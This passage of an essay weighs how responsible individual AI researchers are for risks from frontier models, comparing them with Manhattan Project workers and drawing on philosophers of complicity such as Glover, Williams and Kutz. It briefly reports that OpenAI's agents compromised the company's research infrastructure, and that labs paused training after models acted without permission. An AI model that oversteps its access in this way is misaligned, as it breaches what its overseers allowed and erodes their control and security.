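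These figures measure activity, and progress has sped up much less. In the second quarter, Anthropic's engineers were already producing eight times as much code as in 2024, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In March, 130 of its research staff answered a poll, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR attributes some 80% of that acceleration to AI, according to a summary by Globaia. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

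Researchers disagree about how much faster people must work to double the pace of progress. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that labour would have to speed up about fivefold. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it was seeing. On either view, producing 45 times as much code does not give someone 45 times as much influence over the pace of progress.

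If agents multiply everyone's output equally, Maya still supplies 10/309 of her team's progress and her absence still sets the team back three days, although the team now gets more done in each day. Her share changes only if agents help some people more than others. If she directs them so well that she becomes worth 20 average members, her absence sets the team back nearly six days. If they help her colleagues more, so that she is worth only five average members, the delay is a day and a half.

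One reading of the evidence is that each person now directs far more work. In April 2026, one Anthropic engineer oversaw Claude while it made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors, which the engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. People with more expertise in a subject got more work out of each instruction. At OpenAI, high-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' output in August.

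If agents allowed a company to shrink Maya's team from 300 people to 30, she would contribute about a quarter of its progress, and a three-month vacancy in her role would delay the team by 23 days. Anthropic expects a company of 100 people to be increasingly able to do the work of 1,000. But so far it has adopted agents while growing its own staff more than fivefold in under two years.

The other reading is that skill is becoming less scarce, so each person is easier to replace. In the same study of coding sessions, people from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks. Some teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong, which was one way to pass on unwritten know-how. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions.

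The Rundown AI also describes an OpenAI survey of 101 people, in which the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. In Maya's team that would be 120 people. The question was hypothetical, and nobody had to say which colleagues would go, so the answers probably don't predict well what teams would do.

Research taste may be the skill that stays scarce for longest. Anthropic tested its models' taste on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation. It gave the models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, then compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best model in April 2026 won 64%. This suggests that the models are improving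 quickly, but it doesn't show that they have better judgement than researchers in general, because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly.

Agents have also done well on a whole research project. Anthropic gave them the open AI safety problem of how to use a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had worked on it for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the problem and how to score the answers, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

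In interviews conducted by OpenAI, people at the company credited humans with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

Both readings can be true. A lorry driver moves far more freight than a porter with a handcart, but she is no harder to replace. If the same happens in AI research, influence over its pace will come more from a job, with its chips and AI agents, than from the particular person who holds it. That person would matter mainly for what she chose to do with the chips and agents.

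### Changing what a company builds

A researcher's influence over what a model is like can matter much more than their influence over how soon it is built. Suppose a company is about to build a model that will kill everyone, and that people would otherwise live for another 40 years on average. Delaying the model by three days would give each person three more days of life, while preventing the catastrophe would give them about 14,600 on average. So reducing the chance of the catastrophe by one in 5,000 is worth about as much to the people now alive as a three-day delay.

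A researcher who finds a serious flaw in a model, or persuades her company to test for one, might well reduce the risk by more than one in 5,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so people can easily believe they have reduced the risk when they haven't, or overlook an increase of the same size. The comparison also treats delay and risk as separate, but three more days could give safety researchers time to find the flaw.

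Two researchers recently tried to change the terms on which the whole industry builds its models. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of how OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen over time. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. He proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on this number, and that no company cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with the equivalent record for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and discussed the drawbacks of relying on loss. If the companies adopted such limits, these two people would have helped to change how every later model is built. Their positions allowed them to publish their companies' secrets, which most researchers cannot do.

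A researcher who is neither senior nor worth ten average researchers can still uncover a problem that forces a company to change course. In July 2026 OpenAI learned that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Until August 6, it used most of the computing for experiments of that type with its Astra models to test these improvements. The two-week pause was nearly five times as long as the delay from Maya's vacancy, and it also came with a change in the company's safety practices.

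### A machinist who passed on secrets

David Greenglass had the same trade as Byers and worked at the same laboratory, from August 1944 until February 1946. He helped to make moulds for the explosive lenses, shaped charges that squeezed the plutonium at the centre of the Nagasaki bomb. If he was an average worker, losing him for three months would have delayed the laboratory's work by about an hour.

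In November 1944 Greenglass's wife, Ruth, recruited him to spy for the Soviet Union, at the urging of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. He passed sketches of the lens moulds and other information to a courier. This helped a second country learn how to make the bomb, and the importance of that help does not depend on how much he affected the project's pace.

David Greenglass's information probably did not help the Soviet Union much. Soviet scientists also had Klaus Fuchs's diagram of the plutonium bomb and a detailed description from Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, who was about 19. Scientists who later examined Greenglass's court testimony about the bomb dismissed it as worthless. His sketches may still have helped the Soviet team confirm what Fuchs and Hall had told them.

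The effect of Greenglass's testimony on his own family is much clearer. In 1951 he told the court that his sister, Ethel Rosenberg, had typed his notes. She and her husband were executed two years later. In 1996 he admitted that he had lied about Ethel's part to protect his wife.

Greenglass had a low rank but still had access to secrets that another government badly wanted. Hall, who was also junior, understood the bomb better and seems to have given away more. The damage someone can do by leaking depends more on what they know or can copy than on their rank, so a manager who never sees the drawings may have less to give away than the machinist who works from them.

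A leak from an AI company could have a much larger effect than Greenglass's sketches. The most valuable thing to steal would be a model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves. A Soviet engineer with a sketch of a lens mould still had to learn how to make the lens, but someone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model almost at once, without repeating the research behind it. A technician with access to the right computers could therefore affect who controls a frontier model more than Maya could affect when it is ready.

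Access gives a person the chance to have such an effect, but most people never use that chance. Other machinists at Los Alamos worked on secret parts, and very few are known to have passed anything on. So the fourth step is too strong if it means that every researcher actually changes the outcome a good deal. But many more people than the few hundred elite researchers could change it, including some whose absence would hardly slow the work.

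## Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

A researcher who is easy to replace can say that her company would have built the same model without her, so she has nothing to answer for. Her excuse has three steps:

1. If I refuse, someone else will do the work.
2. So my doing it makes no difference.
3. So I do nothing wrong.

Machinists and data labellers can use the same excuse, usually with better evidence that someone else would do the work. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover tested the excuse on a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly points out that someone else will take the job if he turns it down. People used the same argument to defend British arms sales to South Africa under apartheid.

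Glover noticed that the excuse would clear every torturer who works for a cruel government, since such a government can always find somebody willing to do the job. Most people reject that conclusion, but Glover thought the excuse was hard to refute, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts entirely by their results. He defended a consequentialist view himself and accepted the excuse in some cases.

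### Whether the work really makes no difference

The first step in the argument is the claim that someone else would be hired to do the work. The evidence on replaceability suggests that the field could manage without most AI researchers, but that this is less often true of their own companies.

Even when a company finds a successor at once, the field may still lose a researcher. Suppose a researcher leaves Anthropic and her successor comes from Google. Google fills his old job with someone from a start-up, and the start-up hires someone from a university. At the end of the chain, either a newcomer enters the field or a job stays empty. If experienced researchers are as scarce as employers say, a job will probably stay empty for a while. The field then has one researcher fewer, even though Anthropic has lost nothing. The loss is likely to be small, because the empty job will tend to be one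 of the less important ones.

A small loss is still a difference, and Glover treats "it makes little difference" as a much worse excuse than "it makes no difference". In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, because nobody would notice the loss of a single bean. The villagers go as hungry as before, but every bandit can say that he did no noticeable harm to anyone.

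Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice should count as a fraction of a noticeable harm, not as zero. He calls this the principle of divisibility. In his example, a hundred villagers each have a lunch of a hundred beans, and a hundred bandits each take one bean from every villager. Each bandit does a hundredth of a lunch's worth of harm to a hundred people, which adds up to one lunch. Parfit reasoned the same way about people who each give a pint of water to be shared among many thirsty people.

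The principle matters for Maya, the invented researcher whose three-month absence delayed her team by three days. Suppose the model she works on has a one in ten chance of killing everyone when it comes out. If it does, the delay will have given eight billion people three more days each. Weighted by the one in ten chance, the expected gain is about 6.6 million years of life. But if the model turns out to be safe, the delay makes people wait three days longer for whatever good it does. And if a competitor would release an equally dangerous model on the original date, the delay gains nobody any time, and the second step of Maya's excuse is true.

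Glover thinks it does not help to answer Maya by asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a fair version of the question has to describe her situation fully, including the equally able person waiting to take the job. The laboratories would do the same work whether everyone with such a substitute accepted or refused. A cruder version of the question, which ignores what other people will do, can lead to disaster. For example, a country might disarm because the world would be safer if every country did, and then be the only one to do it.

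### What else a refusal can change

Glover's best reply to the weapons scientist is that the scientist's decision affects more than who fills the job. If he refuses, he can look for more useful work, which a rival who doesn't care about usefulness probably wouldn't have done. His decision may also influence colleagues who respect him. Weapons research becomes slightly more respectable if he takes the job and slightly less so if he refuses on principle. Refusing also lets him campaign against the research without seeming a hypocrite, whereas a rival who lost the job to him would probably just complain about the shortage of jobs.

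The scientist might take the job and work as slowly as he can without being fired. Glover warns that the scientist would then have to deceive people constantly and might find it hard to stay honest in the rest of his life. He might also come to despise himself, and Glover thinks people need some self-respect to act morally at all.

These considerations don't always favour refusing. Glover imagines a little-known scientist with a large family to support and almost no chance of another job. His refusal would influence hardly anyone, and his family would suffer. Glover thinks the excuse works in this case if nothing else counts against taking the job.

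He adds, half in jest, that people who accept the excuse should sometimes keep quiet about it. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, explains the worry that if people believed harmless-seeming participation was acceptable, they would use bad versions of the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour. The excuse depends on a careful estimate of consequences, so it is easy to abuse when the person making the estimate wants the job.

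### When the replacement would be worse

Two years before Glover's article, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George is opposed to such research. The colleague replies that the laboratory will continue without him, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the work with more zeal.

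George has a stronger defence than the weapons scientist because he can say that taking the job keeps out someone worse and so improves the outcome. If he is right, taking it is justified and he does not need an excuse.

AI researchers often argue both that someone else would do their work if they left and that it is better for a careful person to do it. These defences conflict because they make opposite assumptions about how easily a researcher could be replaced. If a substitute would do exactly what she does, the first defence is at its strongest, but it makes no difference whether she stays. If her skill is scarce, the first defence is weak because the work would suffer without her, but she also has more influence over how safe the work is, so it matters more that a careful person has her job.

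She can avoid the conflict by saying that many people have her skills but few share her scruples. That is George's position, and it is consistent, but it helps her only if her scruples change what she does at work. If George pursued the research as keenly as the other chemist would have, the only gain from his taking the job would be his family's income. A researcher who uses this defence ought to be able to say which experiments she would refuse to run, what she would report, and what would make her leave.

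### Staying and leaving

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character, after almost seven years at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, where he mostly studied the risks of AI. He believed that companies like Anthropic were building technology with at least a one in ten chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in the catastrophe. He also thought that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk.

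He joined partly because he thought the world was probably better off with Anthropic than without it. A leading company can study dangerous behaviour in the newest models and tell governments what it finds, which outsiders cannot easily do. He also thought his own work could do good even if the company did harm overall. But he accepted that employees should normally expect to strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so someone who joins a harmful company needs a specific reason to think her own work will do good.

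The only good justification Carlsmith could see for a company trying to build superintelligence now was that someone else might build it anyway. Two companies can each truthfully say this about the other, even though nobody would build it if both stopped. He wanted an enforceable agreement to stop everyone until researchers understood much better how to build it safely. Without such an agreement, he did not think Anthropic should shut down on its own, because some competitors seemed determined to continue whatever anyone else did. A country that disarms alone faces the same problem. But he thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race.

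Coxon thought that his former colleagues at Anthropic relied too much on this kind of reasoning. He said that staff there understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", believing that no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, agreed in a personal statement that companies kept building partly out of fear of less responsible competitors.

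*Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes safety researchers who want to do right but feel trapped. They expect "other, less conscientious people" to replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Joe Benton left to join the evaluator METR because he thinks the public will not demand restraint while it cannot see what the companies are doing. His choice fits Glover's point about more useful work, since what is lost when a researcher leaves depends on what she does next as well as on who replaces her.

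Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, went further in an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He grants that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to release. He also admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing research he loved.

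All of these people think the danger is serious, but they disagree, mainly about whether careful employees change what a company does. Carlsmith himself was wary of relying on Anthropic to do the right thing when this would badly damage its business. The record so far is mixed. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both took steps to pause training while they investigated cases of their models acting without permission, but also that both were said to be working on more powerful models. The pauses came after these incidents had already become an embarrassment, so it is hard to tell whether employees' scruples alone would have been enough.

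George's colleague knew that the other chemist was more zealous. An AI researcher seldom knows who would replace her, and people easily believe they are more responsible than their rivals. Bengio observes that each American company claims to be the only one that will use superintelligence morally, but at most one of these claims can be true. Money may also affect people's judgement. Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic shares for the time being, though he acknowledged they could bias him. Bengio has an interest on the other side. He founded LawZero, a non-profit developing AI that it hopes will be safe by design, and in his letter he asks researchers to come and help organisations like it.

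Bengio's advice could also backfire. If only the most careful researchers follow it, the companies will keep building with a less careful staff. Departures might have a better result if they start what Glover calls a spiral, in which people respond to how many others have already acted, so each act makes the next more likely. For example, a small party that does badly in one election may lose voters at the next because they no longer think it can win. In the same way, a few public resignations could make it easier for other researchers to resign.

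There are signs of such an effect after Coxon left. Marks and Hubinger publicly supported parts of his warning within days, and Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Benton wrote that Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more about his own, and Bengio quoted Coxon in his letter a month later. But these people were already worried. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for ways to slow development, so Coxon may have joined a spiral more than he started one. Nobody has shown that his departure slowed the work.

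### Refusing when it changes nothing

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 even though leaving would not stop the project. He had come with the British team because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he asked to leave when he learned that the Germans had given up. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why, and the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His refusal therefore could not set the public example that Glover had in mind. It did have an effect much later, because he became a leading campaigner against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But he could not have foreseen that, and in 1944 he could truthfully have said that the others would finish the bomb without him.

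Glover calls the idea that a person should refuse to take part in evil, even if it will happen anyway, the "Solzhenitsyn principle". The Russian novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn had said in his Nobel lecture that the lie might come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover objects that other people may suffer when someone refuses to do wrong. He uses another of Williams's examples, in which a visitor to a South American town finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to let nineteen go if he will shoot one himself. If he refuses, he will have killed nobody, but the soldiers will shoot all twenty.

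Glover compares someone too attached to their own virtue with an old woman in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. She is in a lake of fire after a wicked life, and an angel tries to pull her out by an onion she once gave to a beggar. When other sinners catch hold of her, hoping to escape too, she kicks them away, saying the onion is hers, and it breaks. Glover admires many people who refuse to take part in evil, and he writes that their "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". But he thinks people too easily conclude that an admirable person must have made the right choice.

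Williams objected to how utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, reach their answers in these cases. He did not claim that George ought to refuse, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, he even supposed that the visitor should probably shoot the captive. Utilitarians treat George's choice and his rival's as two routes to an outcome, and ask only which is better. But George has built his life around certain convictions, and utilitarianism requires him to set them aside whenever other people's plans make that efficient. Williams thought this destroyed George's integrity, meaning his wholeness as someone who acts from his own commitments.

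Glover replied that people can examine their moral feelings and discount some of them without losing their integrity. Someone revolted by experiments on animals may decide, after thinking about what medicine gains from them, that the reaction was exaggerated. An atheist who feels guilty for staying in bed on a Sunday has good reason to ignore the feeling.

Williams's argument makes sense of Rotblat's decision, because a person can have a reason not to make a bomb that is distinct from the reason to want no bomb to exist. But it doesn't follow that the physicists who stayed were to blame. They were to blame only if the third step of the excuse is wrong and a person can do wrong without making a difference.

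Ordinary theft suggests that "someone else would do it" is not an excuse. A man who steals a bicycle that another thief was about to steal is still a thief. Like Suzy, whose rock broke the bottle just before Billy's would have, he caused the loss, even though the owner would have lost the bicycle anyway.

The legal philosopher John Gardner relies on a similar distinction in *Complicity and causality* (2007). He asks how anyone could be implicated in a wrong without making a difference to it, and concludes that a person can participate in someone else's wrong only by contributing to it causally. A chemist who makes a poison gas is one of the causes of the deaths that follow, even if another chemist was waiting to make it. On Gardner's view, a replaceable researcher can therefore be implicated in what her company does, but someone who only applied for her job cannot.

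### Taking part in a shared project

The philosopher Christopher Kutz goes further and holds that taking part is enough to make someone responsible. His main case is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which he regards as inhumane and strategically worthless, although historians still argue about its military value. According to Peter Levine's blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, about 8,000 airmen flew in 1,000 planes, and many thousands of other people planned and supported the attack. The firestorm killed tens of thousands of civilians. Levine points out that just as many would have died if only 999 planes had flown, so each airman could truthfully say that he had made no difference.

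Kutz still holds each airman accountable for the Dresden firestorm. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes Kutz's Complicity Principle, which makes a participant accountable for what the group does "independently of the actual difference I make". Accountability depends instead on a participatory intention, the intention to do one's part in something that a group is doing. If one friend buys wine for a picnic and another buys cheese, each purchase makes sense only as part of the picnic, and each friend can say "We had a picnic". Each airman can likewise say "We bombed Dresden", although only one of them can say that he dropped a particular bomb.

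Kutz's principle rules out the excuse. If George takes the job, he joins the laboratory's project and is accountable for what it does, however zealous his rival would have been. He may still be right to take it, since what the laboratory does would have been worse without him.

Employees often say that they share only a small part of their employer's aims. Pauer-Studer describes two of Kutz's examples. In one, an engineer designs control modules and has reason to believe his company uses them to make land mines as well as consumer goods. Kutz holds him complicit even if he has doubts about the company's aims. Being complicit here means being responsible, through one's own part, for a wrong that others mainly carry out. In the other example, Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, does research with likely military uses in a university laboratory funded by the US Defense Department. She says, "I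 only work in the lab." Kutz replies that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project the department is funding.

An AI safety researcher might similarly say that she only works on safety. Her tests and repairs may help her company release a model sooner, which is part of Bengio's complaint. But the comparison with Miriam is inexact, because Miriam's research makes weapons more effective, while the safety researcher's may make a model less dangerous. The safety researcher still helps build the model, whether her work makes it better or worse.

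Pauer-Studer thinks that Kutz relies too heavily on psychology. Kutz argues that Miriam could not believe her own disclaimer, given what she does every day, but some people deceive themselves well enough to believe it. Pauer-Studer proposes looking at the job instead. A professional role depends on the rules and aims of the organisation that created it, much as being a basketball player depends on the rules of basketball. If those aims make it incoherent for Miriam to describe her work as harmless, she is complicit, whatever she has persuaded herself to believe. Pauer-Studer's main example is Konrad Morgen, a judge in the Nazi SS.

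Kutz's principle fits Dresden better than it fits an AI company, because the airmen intended to bomb a city, while AI researchers intend to build a useful model and don't want a catastrophe. One could say that the researchers together impose a risk, and that they take part in this intentionally because they know about it. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, offers a clearer solution by widening Kutz's principle to cover people who participate knowingly as well as those who share the group's intention.

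### Whether everyone is guilty

The usual objection is that a principle like this makes nearly everyone guilty. It would include the cook at Los Alamos who had guessed what the laboratory was for, and perhaps everyone who buys stock in a company that makes AI chips. Levine thinks that someone who chooses to buy stock in a company shares in the moral problem if its negligence kills people, even if she had no reason to know about it. He is less sure about a reporter travelling with a military unit that kills a civilian, or about the drivers who all speed on the ring road around Washington, which he estimates causes at least one death a day. If all these people are guilty, we learn very little about a lead researcher by calling her guilty too.

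Kutz (2000) replies in *Complicitous Accountability* that intentionally participating in a wrong makes a person accountable for it "in some form", but doesn't alone determine which form. That depends on how the person is related to the victims and to whoever is judging, and on whether they acted directly or only contributed to what others did. Levine does not think anyone should accuse an individual airman of homicide for the Dresden firestorm. But an airman who said he didn't care what had happened, because he had no effect on the number of deaths, would be morally defective. He ought to feel regret, examine what he did, and perhaps support peace with Germany after the war, obligations that someone who had stayed at home in Iowa would not have.

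On this view, being accountable is much less serious than being guilty in the usual sense. Byers's unease after the bombings is close to the response that Levine thinks an airman owed, and we can think it was appropriate without calling Byers a murderer. However, if a machinist and a physicist are both over the threshold, the principle alone cannot determine which of them is more to blame, or by how much. Comparing them requires an account in which complicity comes in degrees.

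### Degrees of complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that contributing to someone else's wrong can remain wrong in itself and yet be the right thing to do, if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. They developed this account from cases like those of aid workers who have to deal with violent regimes. On this view, George might be right to take the job and still have something to answer for, which he would not if he had an excuse.

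Lepora and Goodin distinguish complicity from carrying out a wrong together. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), a summary of their book, they call people who do wrong together co-principals, and hold that each is fully responsible for the outcome. A complicit person makes only a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary by Joseph Reagle, gives the example of a bank robbery, in which the lookout and the getaway driver are co-principals as much as the robbers with guns. It also counts consultants as co-principals if they customise and install a database that an oppressive regime uses to track innocent people.

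For contributors who are not co-principals, blame depends on four things, according to Lepora and Goodin:

- how bad the main wrong is
- how far the person is responsible for her own contributing act
- how much that act contributes
- how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose

They do not require all four to be high. In their view, someone who contributes knowingly can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. This matters for AI researchers because none of them wants a catastrophe.

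The third item covers how central a contribution is and how essential it is. A contribution is essential if every relevant way the wrong could have happened required it. If someone else would have done the work, the contribution was not essential, which reduces the blame. But "someone else would do it" affects only part of one of the four items. The contribution may still have been large, and the contributor may still have known exactly what it was for.

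The table illustrates these ideas by applying them to typical people in five jobs. Lepora and Goodin do not discuss any of these jobs in this way, and individuals in each job would differ.

| Person | Essential? | Central? | Knowing? | Shared purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge operator | No, others could soon learn the job | Slightly, as one of thousands running the plants | Hardly, since most did not know the product | Wanted to help win the war |
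| Los Alamos machinist | The parts were, but other machinists could make them | Somewhat | Partly: a weapon, but perhaps not which kind | Wanted to help end the war |
| Bomb physicist | Perhaps for a while | Very | Yes, though not how leaders would use the bomb | Wanted the bomb to work, with mixed views on its use |
| Data annotator | No | Slightly, and perhaps for several companies at once | Often not even which model | Usually wanted the pay |
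| Lead researcher on model training | Perhaps to her company, probably not to the field | Very | Yes, though not whether disaster will follow | Wants a capable model and no disaster |

The operator and the annotator are in almost the same position, and so are the physicist and the lead researcher. The machinist falls between the two pairs, closer to the first. If the two projects were equally wrong, the lead researcher would be much more to blame than the machinist, but for reasons that apply equally to the physicist who worked down the corridor from the machinist. The operator's excuse that someone else would have done the job is a good one, but even if she had been hard to replace, her ignorance would have excused her from most of the blame.

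But the table leaves out that the two projects may not be equally wrong. Someone who thinks the atomic bombings saved lives overall may think the machinist was complicit in nothing wrong. Someone who thinks they were a crime, and that the risk from AI is small, might blame him more than the researcher. Anyone who takes that risk as seriously as Hubinger does could reasonably blame the researcher more, although the harm from AI has not happened.

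Responsibility also depends on who counts as a co-principal. If the physicist and the lead researcher are more like members of the gang than people who sold it a car, Lepora and Goodin would hold each of them fully responsible for what they did with their colleagues, no matter how essential either of them was. For the physicist, this would be clearest for building the bomb. Others decided to drop it on a city, and he only contributed to what they did. For the lead researcher, the corresponding wrong would be exposing the public to danger by training the model, which she does with her team.

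A safety researcher's role is harder to classify. If she works on the same model with the same people, she may be a co-principal in building it, even if she has good reasons for being there. If she studies finished models and her team can prevent their release, she is more like an in-house inspector. Her complicity then depends on whether the company listens to her and what she does if it ignores her.

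Someone who leaves a project early still has a part in what it later does, though a different one. In Reagle's summary, a person who helps plan a robbery and backs out before it happens is a co-principal in the conspiracy but only a complicit contributor to the robbery. If building the bombs was wrong in the first place, Rotblat was in a similar position when they fell on Japan, eight months after he had left Los Alamos. Coxon may be in that position now, because models that his former employers release next year may still depend on his three years of research, and he can no longer do anything at work to make them safer.

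## What contributors know and what they can decide

The fifth step of the argument for concentration is that AI researchers know what they are building and are free to leave. On Thompson's view of responsibility, this step matters more than the other four. But a researcher can know about a danger and be free to leave without having any say in what her employer does, including whether it releases a model.

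### What the bomb's builders knew

When Bill Wilcox asked at his job interview what he would be working on at Oak Ridge, he learned only that it was secret, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The Army told workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs. In Live Science's *What was the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein explains that people at other sites made plutonium without knowing why, whereas people at Los Alamos were plainly making atomic bombs. Byers knew only that he was working on a weapon, so the secrecy must have extended to some Los Alamos staff too.

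A worker who asked and got no answer could hardly have done more to find out, so his ignorance was not his fault. But many workers might have taken the job even if they had known. Herman Snyder, a soldier at Oak Ridge, remembered that he and everyone else there were elated when the first bomb fell. Aristotle thought that people who act in ignorance act against their will only if they later regret what they did; otherwise they merely do not act willingly. On this view, Byers has a better excuse than Snyder, even if Snyder knew as little as most workers did, because the bombings shook Byers.

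The scientists at Los Alamos knew what the bomb would do to a city, but not whether anyone would drop it on one. Rotblat had never imagined that the Allies would use it, even against the Germans. The bomb's purpose changed while the scientists were building it.

### What AI researchers know

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. Even so, the workers at Oak Ridge received no comparable warning.

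An electrician at a data centre can read these warnings as easily as a researcher can, whereas an Oak Ridge operator could not have learned about the bomb from a newspaper until it had exploded. The two projects therefore differ most in what people in supporting jobs could know. The core teams differ much less in this respect, and the physicists probably understood the effects of their bomb better than AI researchers understand what their models might do.

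AI researchers know that some well-informed people think a catastrophe is likely enough to worry about. They do not know whether one will happen, and they disagree widely about the odds. Hubinger puts them above 10%, while others in the field think the danger is remote. The bomb's designers faced a similar uncertainty in 1942, when Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe's calculations soon persuaded his colleagues that this was practically impossible, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI.

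### Blame for a risk and blame for a harm

Two drivers read messages on their phones as they pass the same school. Both take the same risk, but only one hits a child. People blame that driver much more, although only luck separates her from the other. The philosopher Thomas Nagel discussed cases like this as examples of moral luck. Someone who thinks luck cannot affect blame will say that both drivers are equally to blame for the risk they took. But the driver who hit the child also owes the child's family an apology and compensation.

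Byers is more like a driver who hits someone without warning. The initial blasts at Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed about 110,000 people, according to a US government figure that Live Science cites, and he had no chance to weigh those deaths beforehand. AI researchers are like the driver who has hit nobody, in that their work has not caused a catastrophe. If their work is wrong, it is wrong because of the risk, and they can be to blame for that whether or not a disaster follows.

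Imposing a risk is not always wrong, since even a careful driver puts other people in some danger. Whether a risk is acceptable usually depends on its size, who benefits, whether the people in danger have agreed to it, and how easily someone could reduce it. AI researchers can point to large possible benefits, but most of the world has not agreed to the risk. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion can defend her work much more easily than one who shares Hubinger's estimate.

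This makes the researcher who takes the warnings seriously look worse than a colleague who ignores them. Chockler and Halpern address this by judging people on what they should have known. A colleague who never looked at the arguments cannot excuse herself with a low estimate. Someone who has studied them and honestly disagrees has a better defence, but she should still allow for being wrong. If she thinks there is a one in five chance that the people who put the risk at 10% are right, and otherwise no risk, her own estimate should be 2%. In a world of eight billion people, that is 160 million expected deaths.

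Someone must also survive a harm to blame anyone for it. After the war, people could criticise the bombings, and the scientists could campaign for arms control. Nobody could do either after human extinction, so responsibility for that risk is useful mainly as a duty to reduce it.

### The freedom to leave

Workers at Hanford left in large numbers. Jerry Saucier, who operated a reactor there, recalled that wages were better than average because the site had to try to keep people. But workers who quit over poor working conditions were not refusing to help make a bomb, because they did not know about it. For the same reason, being free to leave does not make those who stayed more to blame.

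Soldiers had less freedom to leave than civilian scientists. Greenglass, the machinist who passed secrets to the Soviet Union, was in the Army and could not simply resign. Civilian scientists could ask to leave, but Rotblat was the only prominent one who left before the bombings, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

AI researchers have much more security if they leave than wartime workers did. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and Salesforce were competing to hire OpenAI's staff within days of a crisis at the company. Many researchers also have far more savings than most wartime workers had. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion in shares, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

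A researcher who resigns may still lose shares that she would have received by staying, perhaps worth millions of dollars. This makes it harder to leave, but it is a poor excuse for staying. George, the unemployed chemist, needed a job to support his children, whereas she would be giving up the chance to become richer. A banker could not defend helping with a fraud by citing his enormous bonus. But some well-paid researchers have less choice, such as those whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer.

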